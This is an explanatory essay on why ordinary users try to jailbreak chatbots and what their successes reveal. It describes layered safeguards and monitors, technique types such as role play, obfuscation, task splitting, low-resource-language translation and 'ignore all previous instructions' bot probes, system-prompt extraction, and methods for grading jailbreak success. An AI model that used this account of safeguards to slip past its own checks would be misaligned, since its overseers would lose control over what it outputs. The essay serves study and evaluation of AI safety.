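# How ordinary users' jailbreak attempts inform work on AI capability and safety

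## What a jailbreak attempt is and what it runs into

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets it to do something its developer has built safeguards to prevent. The word comes from mobile phones. Owners of early iPhones jailbroke them to change the background image or install pirated software (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, 2023). Jailbreaking a phone took specialist knowledge, but people with no background in security can try to jailbreak a chatbot, because they do it by typing ordinary language into the same box everybody else uses. The safeguards they run into include training the model to decline certain requests, separate AI systems that read the conversation and block parts of it, limits on who may use which abilities, and monitoring after the fact.

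Most of the worry concerns frontier models, a loose name for the most capable models at a given time. Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, was one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5. The public got the version with strong safeguards, and a small group of trusted partners doing defensive security work got the one with fewer. Anthropic did the same in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the pair. Such safeguards restrict the use of a model's abilities without removing them, so a jailbreak can still give a user access to those abilities.

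Public jailbreaking took off after OpenAI released ChatGPT to everyone on 30 November 2022. Its protection was fairly modest, consisting of training to refuse inappropriate requests and a content filter. In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) admitted that the model would sometimes follow harmful instructions and that the filter would miss some unsafe content and block some safe content. It also offered up to $500 in credits through a feedback contest. Under OpenAI's *ChatGPT Feedback Contest Rules* (2022), entrants had until the end of December to submit examples of harmful or untruthful outputs. Users broke the safety features in less than a day, according to a forum post preserved as the AI Incident Database's *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features* (2022), and screenshots spread over Twitter and Reddit. One popular method was to have the chatbot play a character who did not have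 to follow OpenAI's rules. Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* lists curse words, slurs and conspiracy theories among the results. These were more embarrassing than dangerous, but the stakes have risen since. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as able to find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Protections have also expanded, from the single filter of 2022 to several layers of checks.

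### What a developer sets out to withhold

A prohibited output is an answer that the developer's rules say the model must not give. The rules differ between companies and change over time. In ChatGPT's early months they covered hate, self-harm, sex, violence, harassment and deception, as Vice reported. For cybersecurity in 2026 the lines are finer. In a post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

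- **Prohibited use** offers attackers far more than it offers defenders. Writing ransomware is an example, and so is sabotaging a water supply.
- **High-risk dual use** is work that security professionals do with a client's permission and criminals do without it, such as breaking into a network or writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw).
- **Low-risk dual use** leans towards defence, for instance finding flaws that other tools can already find.
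- **Benign use** covers debugging, installing security updates and the like.

Anthropic intends to block the first two groups entirely on Fable 5. A professional and a criminal may send identical requests, so Anthropic refuses both until it has better ways of knowing who is asking. It also sets its safeguards to block many requests that are probably harmless, because this buffer, which it calls the safety margin, lets fewer harmful requests through. A harmless request that a safeguard blocks is a false positive. A user can therefore get around a block on Fable 5 and obtain nothing that Anthropic considered dangerous.

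People disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, claimed to have gotten useful information from Fable 5 on explosives, chemistry and other sensitive subjects, and posted screenshots along with what looked like the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the safety systems, since a true one would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like developing bioweapons. The company has a good case on the system prompt, because it publishes its system prompts itself. But its standard for a true jailbreak is stricter than its own usage in *Redeploying Fable 5*, which describes "minor" jailbreaks that reach only into the safety margin. To judge the rest of Pliny's claim, one would have to know what the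 answers let a person do, because a sensitive subject alone is little evidence of a jailbreak.

### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks Fable 5 for a working exploit against a widely used program. A classifier checks the request before any reply appears. Classifiers are separate, usually smaller AI systems that look for harmful requests and answers. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the check also covers memory, files, search results and material from connected services, so text the user never wrote can trigger it.

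If the classifier flags a request, Fable 5 does not answer it. By default the system reruns the request on Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and shows a notice and the name of the model that wrote the reply. For biology the substitute is Opus 5, which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes as less able to assist a malicious user. The substitute has its own safeguards and may also refuse. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, attempts to extract Opus 5's internal reasoning are blocked outright instead of rerouted. A screenshot of a supposed jailbreak may therefore show an answer from the weaker model, which is no evidence about the stronger one.

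A request that gets past the classifier can still be refused by the model itself, which is trained to decline harmful requests. OpenAI tests this refusal training separately, with the production safeguards off. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreak prompts, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the time and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. For severe biological requests, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports refusal rates of 98.2% for Astra and 10.3% for Sol. The comparison somewhat favors Astra, since OpenAI's automated attackers wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier models. But half the prompts came from an attacker that had no part in producing Astra's training data, so Astra had not simply learned the test. Astra still failed to refuse about one cyber prompt in twelve, which is a fair argument for not relying on refusals alone.

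The checks continue after the model begins to write. A classifier can stop a Fable 5 answer midway. For some higher-risk uses of Astra, OpenAI also monitors the model's activations, the internal numbers a network computes as it works. When the activations suggest that a harmful passage is coming, the system pauses the response while a second check decides whether to block it. A fast classifier also screens every conversation for biology and cybersecurity content and sends anything it flags to a slower reasoning model, which can block the response. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two will tend to fail on different requests, which means the classifier may still catch a phrasing that gets past the model.

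A jailbreak attempt can have consequences even after the model has answered. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days so that it can analyse patterns of misuse, even for customers whose contracts had promised no retention, as TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports. At OpenAI, an account that crosses a risk threshold may go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a person. OpenAI may then watch the account more closely, restrict what it can reach, or suspend or ban it. Repeated attempts are among the risk signals, so the persistence that jailbreaking usually requires also makes an account more conspicuous. Astra refuses more requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk, so two people who type the same words may see different results, which makes it harder to reproduce someone else's claim.

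### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Most jailbreak techniques give the model a role to play, disguise the wording of a request (obfuscation), or split a forbidden task into pieces that look innocent. The type of technique is a poor guide to how much it unblocks. A narrow jailbreak unblocks little beyond one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours without having to be redesigned for each request.

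Developers worry far more about the universal kind, and OpenAI's account of biological misuse shows why. The company is less concerned about one bad response getting past one layer, because it expects that a would-be attacker would need help again and again, with troubleshooting fitted to each step. A narrow jailbreak runs out after the first step or two. A universal one could keep going. (How bad a given jailbreak is depends on other things as well, such as what the answer adds to tools people already have.)

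Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 at the end of June 2026, and TechCentral.ie reports more than 1,000 hours of testing before launch. But Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant, and OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks likely exist for every model built on deep learning. The realistic aim is to make universal jailbreaks slow and expensive to find.

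### Prompt injection, crime and complaints

Prompt injection is hostile text planted in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, in the hope that the model will obey it. The user attacks the safeguards in a jailbreak but is usually the victim of a prompt injection, which might steer an agent (a model that acts through software tools) into leaking the user's files. Usage is not quite settled, since OpenAI also calls users' own attempts to override a developer's instructions "direct" prompt injection, which overlaps with jailbreaking. OpenAI reports separate tests for planted text. The security firm Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks and estimated that at least one of 15 tries would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios against Astra, down from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

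Criminal misuse depends on what someone does with a model and need not involve a jailbreak. OpenAI's threat planning includes users who make individually permissible requests across several sessions or accounts, then combine the results into an attack. Jailbreaking a model doesn't necessarily involve a crime, either. Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people about attacking language models in the weeks after ChatGPT's release and came to define the activity as non-malicious. However, they recruited people who posted openly about it, and someone planning a fraud would have been unlikely to volunteer.

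Ordinary complaints about refusals differ from jailbreak attempts because the user isn't after something the developer means to withhold. When Fable 5 blocks a harmless request, that is a false positive, and Anthropic wants users to report it through the feedback button. Rewording a blocked question is not in itself a jailbreak attempt either, and Anthropic's help page suggests editing the message and trying again. These complaints will remain common as long as safeguards tighten. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests it ought to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%.

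### From a single try to a paid test

An ordinary user here means anyone whom no company pays to test models. Some try a trick once, perhaps one copied from a friend, and never think of it again. Skill seems to matter less than one might expect. Inie and colleagues cite a 92-person study by Yu and colleagues in which people without computational training could still jailbreak models effectively, though participants who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to do better. Other users are hobbyists, such as a Reddit user who told Inverse about writing a new jailbreak because the scene had gone quiet, and partly to join those who had written earlier ones. A few independent jailbreakers, including Pliny the Liberator, have become well enough known that companies respond to them in the press.

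The groups overlap. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed included an artist, a professional penetration tester (someone hired to break into computer systems), several research scientists and a person who did inventory at a weed farm. Hardly any formal teams for attacking language models existed then, and the paper uses "red-teaming" for the whole informal activity. In security work generally, the term means only organised adversarial testing. That narrower sense is more useful now that such teams exist, and it excludes the casual probing that ordinary users do, unpaid and unplanned.

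Red-teaming and casual probing differ in their targets and in how success is judged. Inie and colleagues note that definitions of red-teaming agree that it needs a set goal, whereas a casual prober may move from swear words to chemistry in one evening and stop at whatever looks striking. A casual prober can also generally judge success only by how the answer looks. When four private organisations tested Astra's safeguards for OpenAI, a finding counted only if it unlocked behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid and left the model competent at the task, which OpenAI checked on a benchmark of exploit writing. None of the four found a jailbreak that met both conditions.

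OpenAI also asked these testers for the full sequence of each attack so that its staff could reproduce it, and it let them see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. An ordinary user sees a refusal or a notice and has to guess the cause. Often the only record of the attempt is a screenshot that leaves out the failed tries.

The last difference is consent, since paid testers work by invitation. Anthropic's usage policy allows security research if the researcher owns the system, has the owner's authorisation, or is working within an authorised bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. A hobbyist probing a chatbot at home usually has no such permission, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists attempts to get round the company's safeguards as prohibited under its usage policies.

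## Who tries to get prohibited answers, and why

Much of what is known about jailbreakers' motives comes from video interviews that Inie and colleagues conducted with 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023. The researchers first approached the people who posted most about breaking language models on Twitter, Slack and Discord, then asked each of them whom else to interview. The participants included PhD students, a game designer, a startup founder and an unemployed person, and their employers included Microsoft, Google and several universities. Nearly all were men. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and four agreed to an interview.

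The researchers used grounded theory, a method from sociology that builds an explanation from what people say instead of testing one fixed in advance. After the first interview, they began asking participants to share their screens and attack a model live, because concrete examples improved the conversation. They recorded almost 27 hours of video. They attached 265 different tags to more than 2,000 passages, grouped the tags into 16 categories, and used those to explain what the activity is, why people do it and how. By the 28th interview, new conversations were adding little.

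The paper's definition has five parts. The activity is limit-seeking: people try to get a model to do something its creators did not want. It is non-malicious, and people do it without automated tools. They rely on a community whose members borrow and adapt each other's prompts. They also have an "alchemist mindset", a willingness to mix things together without knowing why they work. One participant compared it to hacking at something with a machete. The paper also sorts the methods into 12 strategies and 35 techniques, which fall into five broad types: changes to the language or format of a request, persuasion, imagined worlds with different rules, fiction and role play, and general ploys such as starting again. Most of the amateurs spent between fifteen minutes and an afternoon on an attempt.

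"Non-malicious" is the weakest part of the definition, since it partly reflects the choice to study people who shared their jailbreaks openly. During the study, participants saw some techniques stop working from one week to the next. The motives have probably changed less. But the researchers declined on principle to count how many people held each one, so the interviews are a good guide to which motives exist but not to how common they are.

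### How many people try

The most useful figures come from a British survey, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025). In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 adults and analysed answers from 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. They asked whether the chatbot had ever refused a task and, if so, whether the person had tried to get the answer anyway. Of the 906, 351 reported a refusal and 231 reported trying to get past one, which is about a quarter of the sample and roughly two-thirds of those who had been refused.

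Survey respondents, who could give more than one reason, cited three almost equally often: exploring the chatbot's capabilities and boundaries (129 mentions), entertainment (121) and looking for specific information (120). This corrects the impression from the interviews, in which people rarely mentioned wanting a particular piece of information. It makes sense that people who post jailbreaks for an audience care less about the content than people who wanted an answer. However, the survey offered only these three reasons and a box for others, so it doesn't measure how many people act out of worry, ambition or greed.

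A quarter is probably too high for jailbreaking in the strict sense, because the question covered anyone who had pushed back against a refusal, including people who reworded a harmless request until the chatbot understood it. Grosse and Ebert wonder whether "exploring a new technology" better describes most cases. Women made up 42% of the sample but only 26% of those who had tried. Inie and colleagues, who also found few women, had guessed that men's greater interest in tinkering with technology might explain the gap. In the survey, people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about chatbots also tried more often, but neither gender nor knowledge predicted attempts once the researchers put all the factors into one statistical model.

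Chat logs don't depend on people's memories, but they don't record intent. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) covers 2.2 million conversations from public chatbots, a site for sharing ChatGPT conversations and two hacking events. It counts a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if software rated the user's side as toxic, and as a success if the chatbot's side was toxic as well. About 5% of conversations counted as attempts or successes. On measures such as vocabulary, readability and predictability, the attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary chat, which fits the interviewees' view that anyone can jailbreak a chatbot.

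The labels are crude, however. A user who swears at a chatbot and gets sworn at in return counts as having succeeded, while someone who politely asks for something dangerous may be labeled ordinary. This method is most likely to miss the most carefully disguised attempts, so I would not read the 5% as an estimate of how many people jailbreak, or the complexity result as an upper limit on their skill.

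In the only collection whose dates span a long period, Creo and colleagues found that users' toxicity stayed about level while the chatbot's fell in June 2023, so better safeguards did not obviously discourage people from trying.

### "What can it really do?"

People who want to measure a model's abilities end up asking for things it is supposed to withhold. They can find out how well it writes sonnets by asking for one, but a refusal looks the same whether the model would have done the task brilliantly, badly or not at all. Ordinary use gradually reveals how well the model does permitted tasks, so the abilities that remain unknown are mostly the ones it refuses to demonstrate.

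Developers make jailbreaking more tempting by restricting the abilities they consider most powerful. On Fable 5, Anthropic aims to block the discovery of software flaws that other widely available models can't find, and is less strict about flaws they can. This is a sensible safeguard because it focuses on what an attacker would gain, but it also means that users comparing Fable 5 with its rivals see the least of its abilities in the areas where it is furthest ahead.

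Prohibited requests are also convenient tests. One of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed said that much of the difficulty with these models was knowing what to ask for, and that ideas came easily once there was a goal. A forbidden topic gives the user a goal and a rough way to tell whether they have reached it. Participants described games where the player had to get the model to give a recipe for methamphetamine, suggest cannibalism or explain how to raise the dead. Instructions for raising the dead have no practical use, so the attraction must have been getting the model to answer. Another participant would start with a question like "would it do this?" and spend an hour or two on trial and error.

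In VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, Pliny the Liberator similarly hoped that jailbreaks would make people aware of the "true capabilities" of current AI. But Pliny also described an intense dislike of being told no, and called each new jailbreak a personal victory over the companies' researchers and resources. A stronger safeguard may be a more attractive target for someone with that temperament.

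### Play, status and money

Plenty of people try to get prohibited answers because it is fun. Alex Albert, who founded the prompt-sharing site Jailbreak Chat, told Fortune (2023) that getting a forbidden answer felt like unlocking the next level of a video game. Failed attempts can be fun too. One of Inie and colleagues' participants wanted a fight scene between Tom Bombadil, from *The Lord of the Rings*, and the Marvel character Drax. The participant never got the fight, but preferred the story the model wrote instead, in which the two sat in the woods, discussed their inner feelings and hugged.

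An audience gives people another reason to continue. Another participant recalled a post about a ChatGPT parody that about 100,000 people saw, and many mentioned the social credit that came from adding something good to the discussion. Albert's newsletter had several thousand followers within months of its launch. This status depends on being seen to play fair. Participants were careful to credit other people for their prompts and refused to take that credit themselves.

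In the early interviews, the financial motive was mostly a salary. Some participants already attacked models for a living, and one said the aim was to get hired to do it. Albert later joined Anthropic and was its head of developer relations by the time SiliconANGLE published *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models’ behavior*. Companies now also pay prizes for jailbreaks, though not everybody wants to work on their terms. Pliny turned down a challenge from Anthropic, according to Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, and leads a group of 28 hackers that favours radical transparency.

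Others sell access to jailbroken models. Todd reports in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that researchers traced Kriminal.ai, a subscription chatbot advertised to cybercriminals, to jailbroken access to Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot.

### Harmless requests that get blocked

Some people try to get past a refusal because they think it is a mistake. Two of Grosse and Ebert's respondents wrote in their own reasons, and both described such a case. One had trouble with a gory scene while writing a book with a chatbot's help. The other knew that the chatbot had misread the request and felt they were "doing nothing wrong".

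Refusals seem to annoy people more than partial answers do. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) paired neutral-looking questions with either a harmless or a harmful motive. A request for classic jokes, for example, could come from a humorist compiling a book or from someone looking for material to use against a group of people. Flat refusals drew the most negative reactions, and partial answers drew the least negative. The study measured how people felt about the answers, not what they did next, so it is only indirect evidence about jailbreaking.

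As safeguards widen, more people with innocent purposes probably try to get around them. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger safety margin than its earlier models, and each harmless request the safeguards block gives the user a reason to look for a workaround. Grosse and Ebert suggest that developers do not need to defend strictly against every attempt and could offer something like an experimental mode, with looser limits, when the stakes are low.

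### Worry about harm and doubts about safety claims

Many of the people Inie and colleagues spoke to said they were trying to prevent harm. They worried more about misinformation, automated hacking, and products that an outsider could take over by typing the right words than about offensive language, which got most of the press coverage at the time. One participant described being shown a website that wrote and illustrated children's stories on request. The participant explained the site's weakness to the person who had shown it to them, who tried the attack, and the children's site began producing pictures of beheadings. The participant argued that developers have to know about such attacks because some products are unsafe to build until somebody finds a fix.

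Others wanted to undermine a company's confidence. One interviewee did not want Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, or the public to believe that Altman had his models under control. A jailbreak suits this purpose because a single success disproves a claim that something can't be done. It is much less useful against the claims companies make now. Anthropic already concedes that no model is likely to be fully resistant, so finding a jailbreak for Fable 5 does not contradict the company's claims. A critic would have to show that the jailbreak is broad, or that it gives real help with something dangerous.

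A newer use of jailbreaking is to identify bots. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) presents it as a way for social media users to resist automated accounts that inflame conflicts. The user replies to a suspicious account with a harmless task and an attempt to override its instructions. If the account complies, it is probably running on a language model, though a person could also comply as a joke. The paper's argument is conceptual, and its example, a screenshot in which an account with a Russian flag reveals itself as a bot, is unverified. Unlike users with other motives, these users have no interest in a forbidden answer and only want a reply that shows a machine wrote it.

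### Reading the hidden instructions

Some users want to see the system prompt, which a chatbot normally doesn't display. VentureBeat's *Anthropic releases AI model system prompts winning praise for transparency* describes uncovering these prompts as a hobby among jailbreakers. Pliny posted the supposed Fable 5 prompt within about a day of the model's release, according to AlphaSignal's *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents*. The leaked text was 1,585 lines long.

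People want to see system prompts largely for practical reasons. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, calls them a sort of unofficial manual. Readers can also find hints of past problems in them, because an instruction not to do something often means that an earlier model did it. Willison, whom Inie and colleagues interviewed, had a different reason for wanting to see a hidden prompt in OpenAI's GPT-5. It appeared to take precedence over the instructions he supplied as a developer, and he wrote that he would be much more comfortable with it if he knew exactly what it contained.

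Anthropic says that getting Claude to reveal its system prompt is not a cybersecurity risk and that the company does not intend to prevent it. This is easier to understand given that Fable 5's protective classifiers are separate systems, so someone who has read the whole prompt still has to get a dangerous request past them. Since no safeguard is meant to prevent it, extracting Claude's system prompt isn't really a jailbreak, even when it takes skill.

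Anthropic began publishing the system prompts for its chat models in August 2024, starting with Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and promised to keep them up to date (Willison, 2024). Albert, the former jailbreak collector, announced that the disclosures would be regular, but SiliconANGLE observed that he gave no reason for them. Publication lets users compare a supposed leak with the official text.

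Anthropic does not publish all of its system prompts, so users still have something to extract. In May 2025 the published Claude 4 prompts omitted the instructions for using tools such as web search, and Willison had to rely on a leak to read them. By September 2026 Anthropic was publishing current and past prompts for its consumer apps, but not for Cowork or its programming tool, Claude Code, according to Willison (2026) in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*.

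## What a prohibited answer shows about a model's abilities

Someone who gets a chatbot to answer a forbidden question has found a gap in its safeguards. That doesn't prove the model has a dangerous ability, because the answer may be wrong, too vague to use, or no better than what a search engine gives. Refusals are just as hard to interpret. Researchers who have re-examined supposed jailbreaks have often found much less usable information in them than the original success counts suggested.

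### What a refusal leaves open

A model may be able to do a task that it refuses. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so a user who asks Fable 5 for an exploit and gets blocked learns about its safeguards but not about what the underlying model can do.

A model that refuses a request is sometimes also unable to carry it out. To test whether Opus 5 could run an influence campaign by itself, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version, which follows requests that the public model would turn down. That version fell well short of what an autonomous campaign would need. The fully trained model refused, so only Anthropic could tell that it had little ability to do the task.

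Refusals also interfere with formal testing. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, independent evaluators found that Fable 5 flagged science questions as biology or cybersecurity and handed them to Opus 4.8 mid-task. The switch appeared in a separate log entry, not in the response. The evaluators therefore had to separate the tasks Fable 5 had done alone from those where the weaker model had written some or all of the answer. Fable 5 ranked highest on the questions it answered alone.

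Willingness and ability also vary separately from one model to another. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological topics. It measured each model's knowledge, its resistance to an AI attacker over several turns, and how usable its answers were when it complied. The correlations between the three measures were weak to moderate, from about 0.33 to 0.56. Models with similar knowledge differed widely in resistance, and the most resistant models did not give less usable answers when they complied. Twelve models is a small sample, but it is enough to make refusal a poor basis for judging a model's knowledge.

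### Checking an answer

If the model does answer, somebody has to establish several things before the answer counts as evidence of a dangerous ability:

1. The answer is correct.
2. It has enough detail for a person to act on.
3. It holds up against what the same model produces without restrictions.
4. A search or a weaker model would not have given the same thing.
5. The model can do it again.

People who ask prohibited questions seldom have the expertise to judge whether the answers are correct. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) examines an earlier claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time. The published example seemed to show bomb-making instructions, but it broke off partway through. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result and read the full answers, they found mostly empty or incoherent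 text with nothing usable about explosives. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) explains that a jailbroken model can make up facts or give instructions that don't work, just as it can on any other subject. Software is easier to check because one can run an exploit in a safe environment, whereas testing a biology protocol may require a laboratory.

An answer can also be correct but useless. For example, "Obtain the materials, then combine them carefully" contains no mistakes. If the subject is a weapon, this answer breaks the developer's rules and would look bad in a screenshot, but it wouldn't help someone who didn't already know how to make one.

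Comparing an answer with an unrestricted model's is the check that outsiders can least often make. Without it, nobody knows whether a poor answer reflects a weak model or a jailbreak that degraded its performance. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) names this missing baseline as one of two main flaws in jailbreak evaluations and suggests that developers give researchers access to versions without refusal training.

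A model's answer on a dangerous subject may add little to what people can already get from other tools. Souly and colleagues chose forbidden questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. This made the answers easy to grade and safe to publish, but a model could get a perfect score without giving anyone more than a search would. Weaker models can also serve as a comparison. Anthropic found that several, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same software flaws that Amazon's researchers had gotten from Fable 5.

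A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model, without using a jailbreak. None succeeded on a single try. When they sent each request 100 times, half of the requests produced at least one answer that their strictest grader accepted. By the researchers' own informal reading, the figure was about 42%.

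The arithmetic behind this is simple. If each try has the same chance p of succeeding, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success rises to about 60% after 90 tries, although the model has not become any easier to jailbreak. So one refusal is weak evidence that the model will always refuse, and one success may be the lucky try out of a hundred. That success still matters to a developer that wants no harmful answers at all, but it is less useful to an attacker who has a hundred answers and can't tell which is right.

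### How apparent successes get overcounted

Early jailbreak studies often counted an answer as a success if it contained no stock refusal phrases. This method takes little effort, but it also counts nonsense as a success. Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers from four models. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching scored the answers an average of 0.484 higher than the people did.

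StrongREJECT, the test they built in response, has an AI model grade each answer for usefulness. The grader decides whether the model refused, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the answer is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore scores zero, and so does an answer with the lowest rating for both qualities. An answer rated 2 for specificity and 4 for being convincing would score 0.5. The grader's average error in either direction was 0.077, and it overrated answers by only 0.012 on average. The weak point is the word "convincing". A grader that doesn't know the subject may give high marks to a fluent falsehood, as a person might.

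StrongREJECT's grades have matched human judgments reasonably well. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six graders with human labels on two sets of answers. StrongREJECT came second on both, agreeing with the human label 89.5% and 93% of the time. JADES, which came first, breaks the forbidden question into smaller ones and grades the answer to each. In one of the sets, the model had gone along with every request, but people judged only 73 of the 330 answers to be successful jailbreaks.

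The main experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows most clearly how much the choice of grader can matter. They tried eight kinds of attack on three small open models. Translating requests into less common languages had the highest success rate of the eight, 96%, when graded by phrase matching, but the lowest, 2.7%, under a grader that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. When the researchers looked at the final answers from one model, they found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. Phrase matching counted these as successes because the model had not refused.

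Studies usually count an attack as successful if the grader passes any one of its answers, so even a good grader's mistakes add up when an attack generates many answers. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), correcting for the grader's false alarms moved the attack with the best reported success rate to last place.

Graders miss real successes too. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared several graders with human majority votes on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the job caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, though about one in six of the answers it flagged was not harmful. Three general chat models used as graders raised similar or fewer false alarms but caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers. Such differences between graders can reverse a comparison between models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a study in which one jailbreak,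 graded by a fixed set of rules, had a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the grader, the rates were 64% and 36%.

### Judging the successes again

Recent models write better, so their failures may be harder to spot. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran automated attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 using 7,826 harmful requests, and later added Fable 5.1. A scoring model flagged apparent successes as the attacks ran. Five models from five companies then rejudged every flagged answer, and Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four of them found the answer harmful. Of the 6,840 flagged answers, 3,217 (about 47%) met this threshold.

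The share of flagged answers that held up depended heavily on the attack. For attacks that kept rewriting a single prompt in response to refusals, it was only 15.5% for Opus 4.8 and 29.6% for Fable 5. For one-off persuasion, it was 55.2% and 54.1%. An attack that continues until a scorer flags an answer as harmful will find answers that are wrongly flagged as well as ones that are really harmful, which may explain some of the difference. The shares were much higher for Fable 5.1, at 71.8% for persuasion and 93.8% for a branching search through many prompts, but the search on that model used a different scorer, so the 93.8% is hard to compare with the other figures.

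The 47% also depends partly on the four-out-of-five rule. Of the five judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash rated the fewest flagged answers harmful, at 20%, and GPT-6 Astra Pro rated the most, at 66.5%. On the two kinds of attack that all three models faced, the success rate against Opus 4.8 was 10.39% if one judge's vote was enough and 1.37% if the vote had to be unanimous. Nobody has checked a large sample by hand. Because the panel reviewed only flagged answers, it could remove false successes but could not find real ones that the first scorer had missed.

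Reading only the top of an answer would have caused different errors. Franco found that, in a sample of Fable 5.1 answers on which the judges had agreed unanimously, about a fifth opened by declining, objecting or promising to educate, then supplied the requested material anyway. A screenshot of only the first few lines would have made these look like refusals. In the Scots Gaelic example, by contrast, the visible part looked dangerous but the rest was empty.

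Franco's results also show how much a jailbreak's success rate can depend on how often the model replies. In the matched comparison, Fable 5 responded to 56.1% of the attempts and Opus 4.8 to 91%. The branching search succeeded in 5% of attempts against Fable 5 and 8.5% against Opus 4.8. Among attempts that drew a response, the two rates were almost equal at about 10%, so much of Fable 5's advantage under that method came from replying less often. Persuasion, however, succeeded clearly less often against Fable 5 even among the attempts it answered.

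A confirmed jailbreak in this study is a harmful answer, but it doesn't necessarily demonstrate ability. The requests range from ransomware to insults, and models were already known to be able to write insults. Even on technical subjects, AI judges tend to score answers too high. Jin and colleagues had three experts grade a sample of answers and found that their AI judge ranked them in a broadly similar order but scored their harmfulness 18.4 points higher on a 100-point scale. They use the judge to compare models, not to measure how dangerous any one model is.

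### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak that gets a model to answer can also make the answer worse. Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model without safety training that would have answered anyway. The jailbreaks that were best at getting other models to comply tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers. The same thing happened when they gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions wrapped in the jailbreaks.

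Nikolić and colleagues named this loss the jailbreak tax and found a way to measure it without having to judge bomb recipes. They took questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and made models refuse them, either through instructions or through extra training. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. In another version, they reworded sums to involve bombs or drug trafficking so that a model's own safeguards would object. The tax is

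relative loss = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ baseline accuracy

where baseline accuracy is the model's score before anyone taught it to refuse. Only questions that the jailbroken model actually answered count towards its score, so refusals don't make the tax look bigger.

The jailbreak tax, or loss of accuracy, ranged from almost nothing to 92%, and jailbreaks that worked more often did not reliably cause larger or smaller losses. In one of the reworded problems, about quantities of contraband, the right answer was 20 kilograms. The jailbroken model explained its reasoning in detail but answered 7. A reader who didn't know the right answer would probably have considered the jailbreak a complete success.

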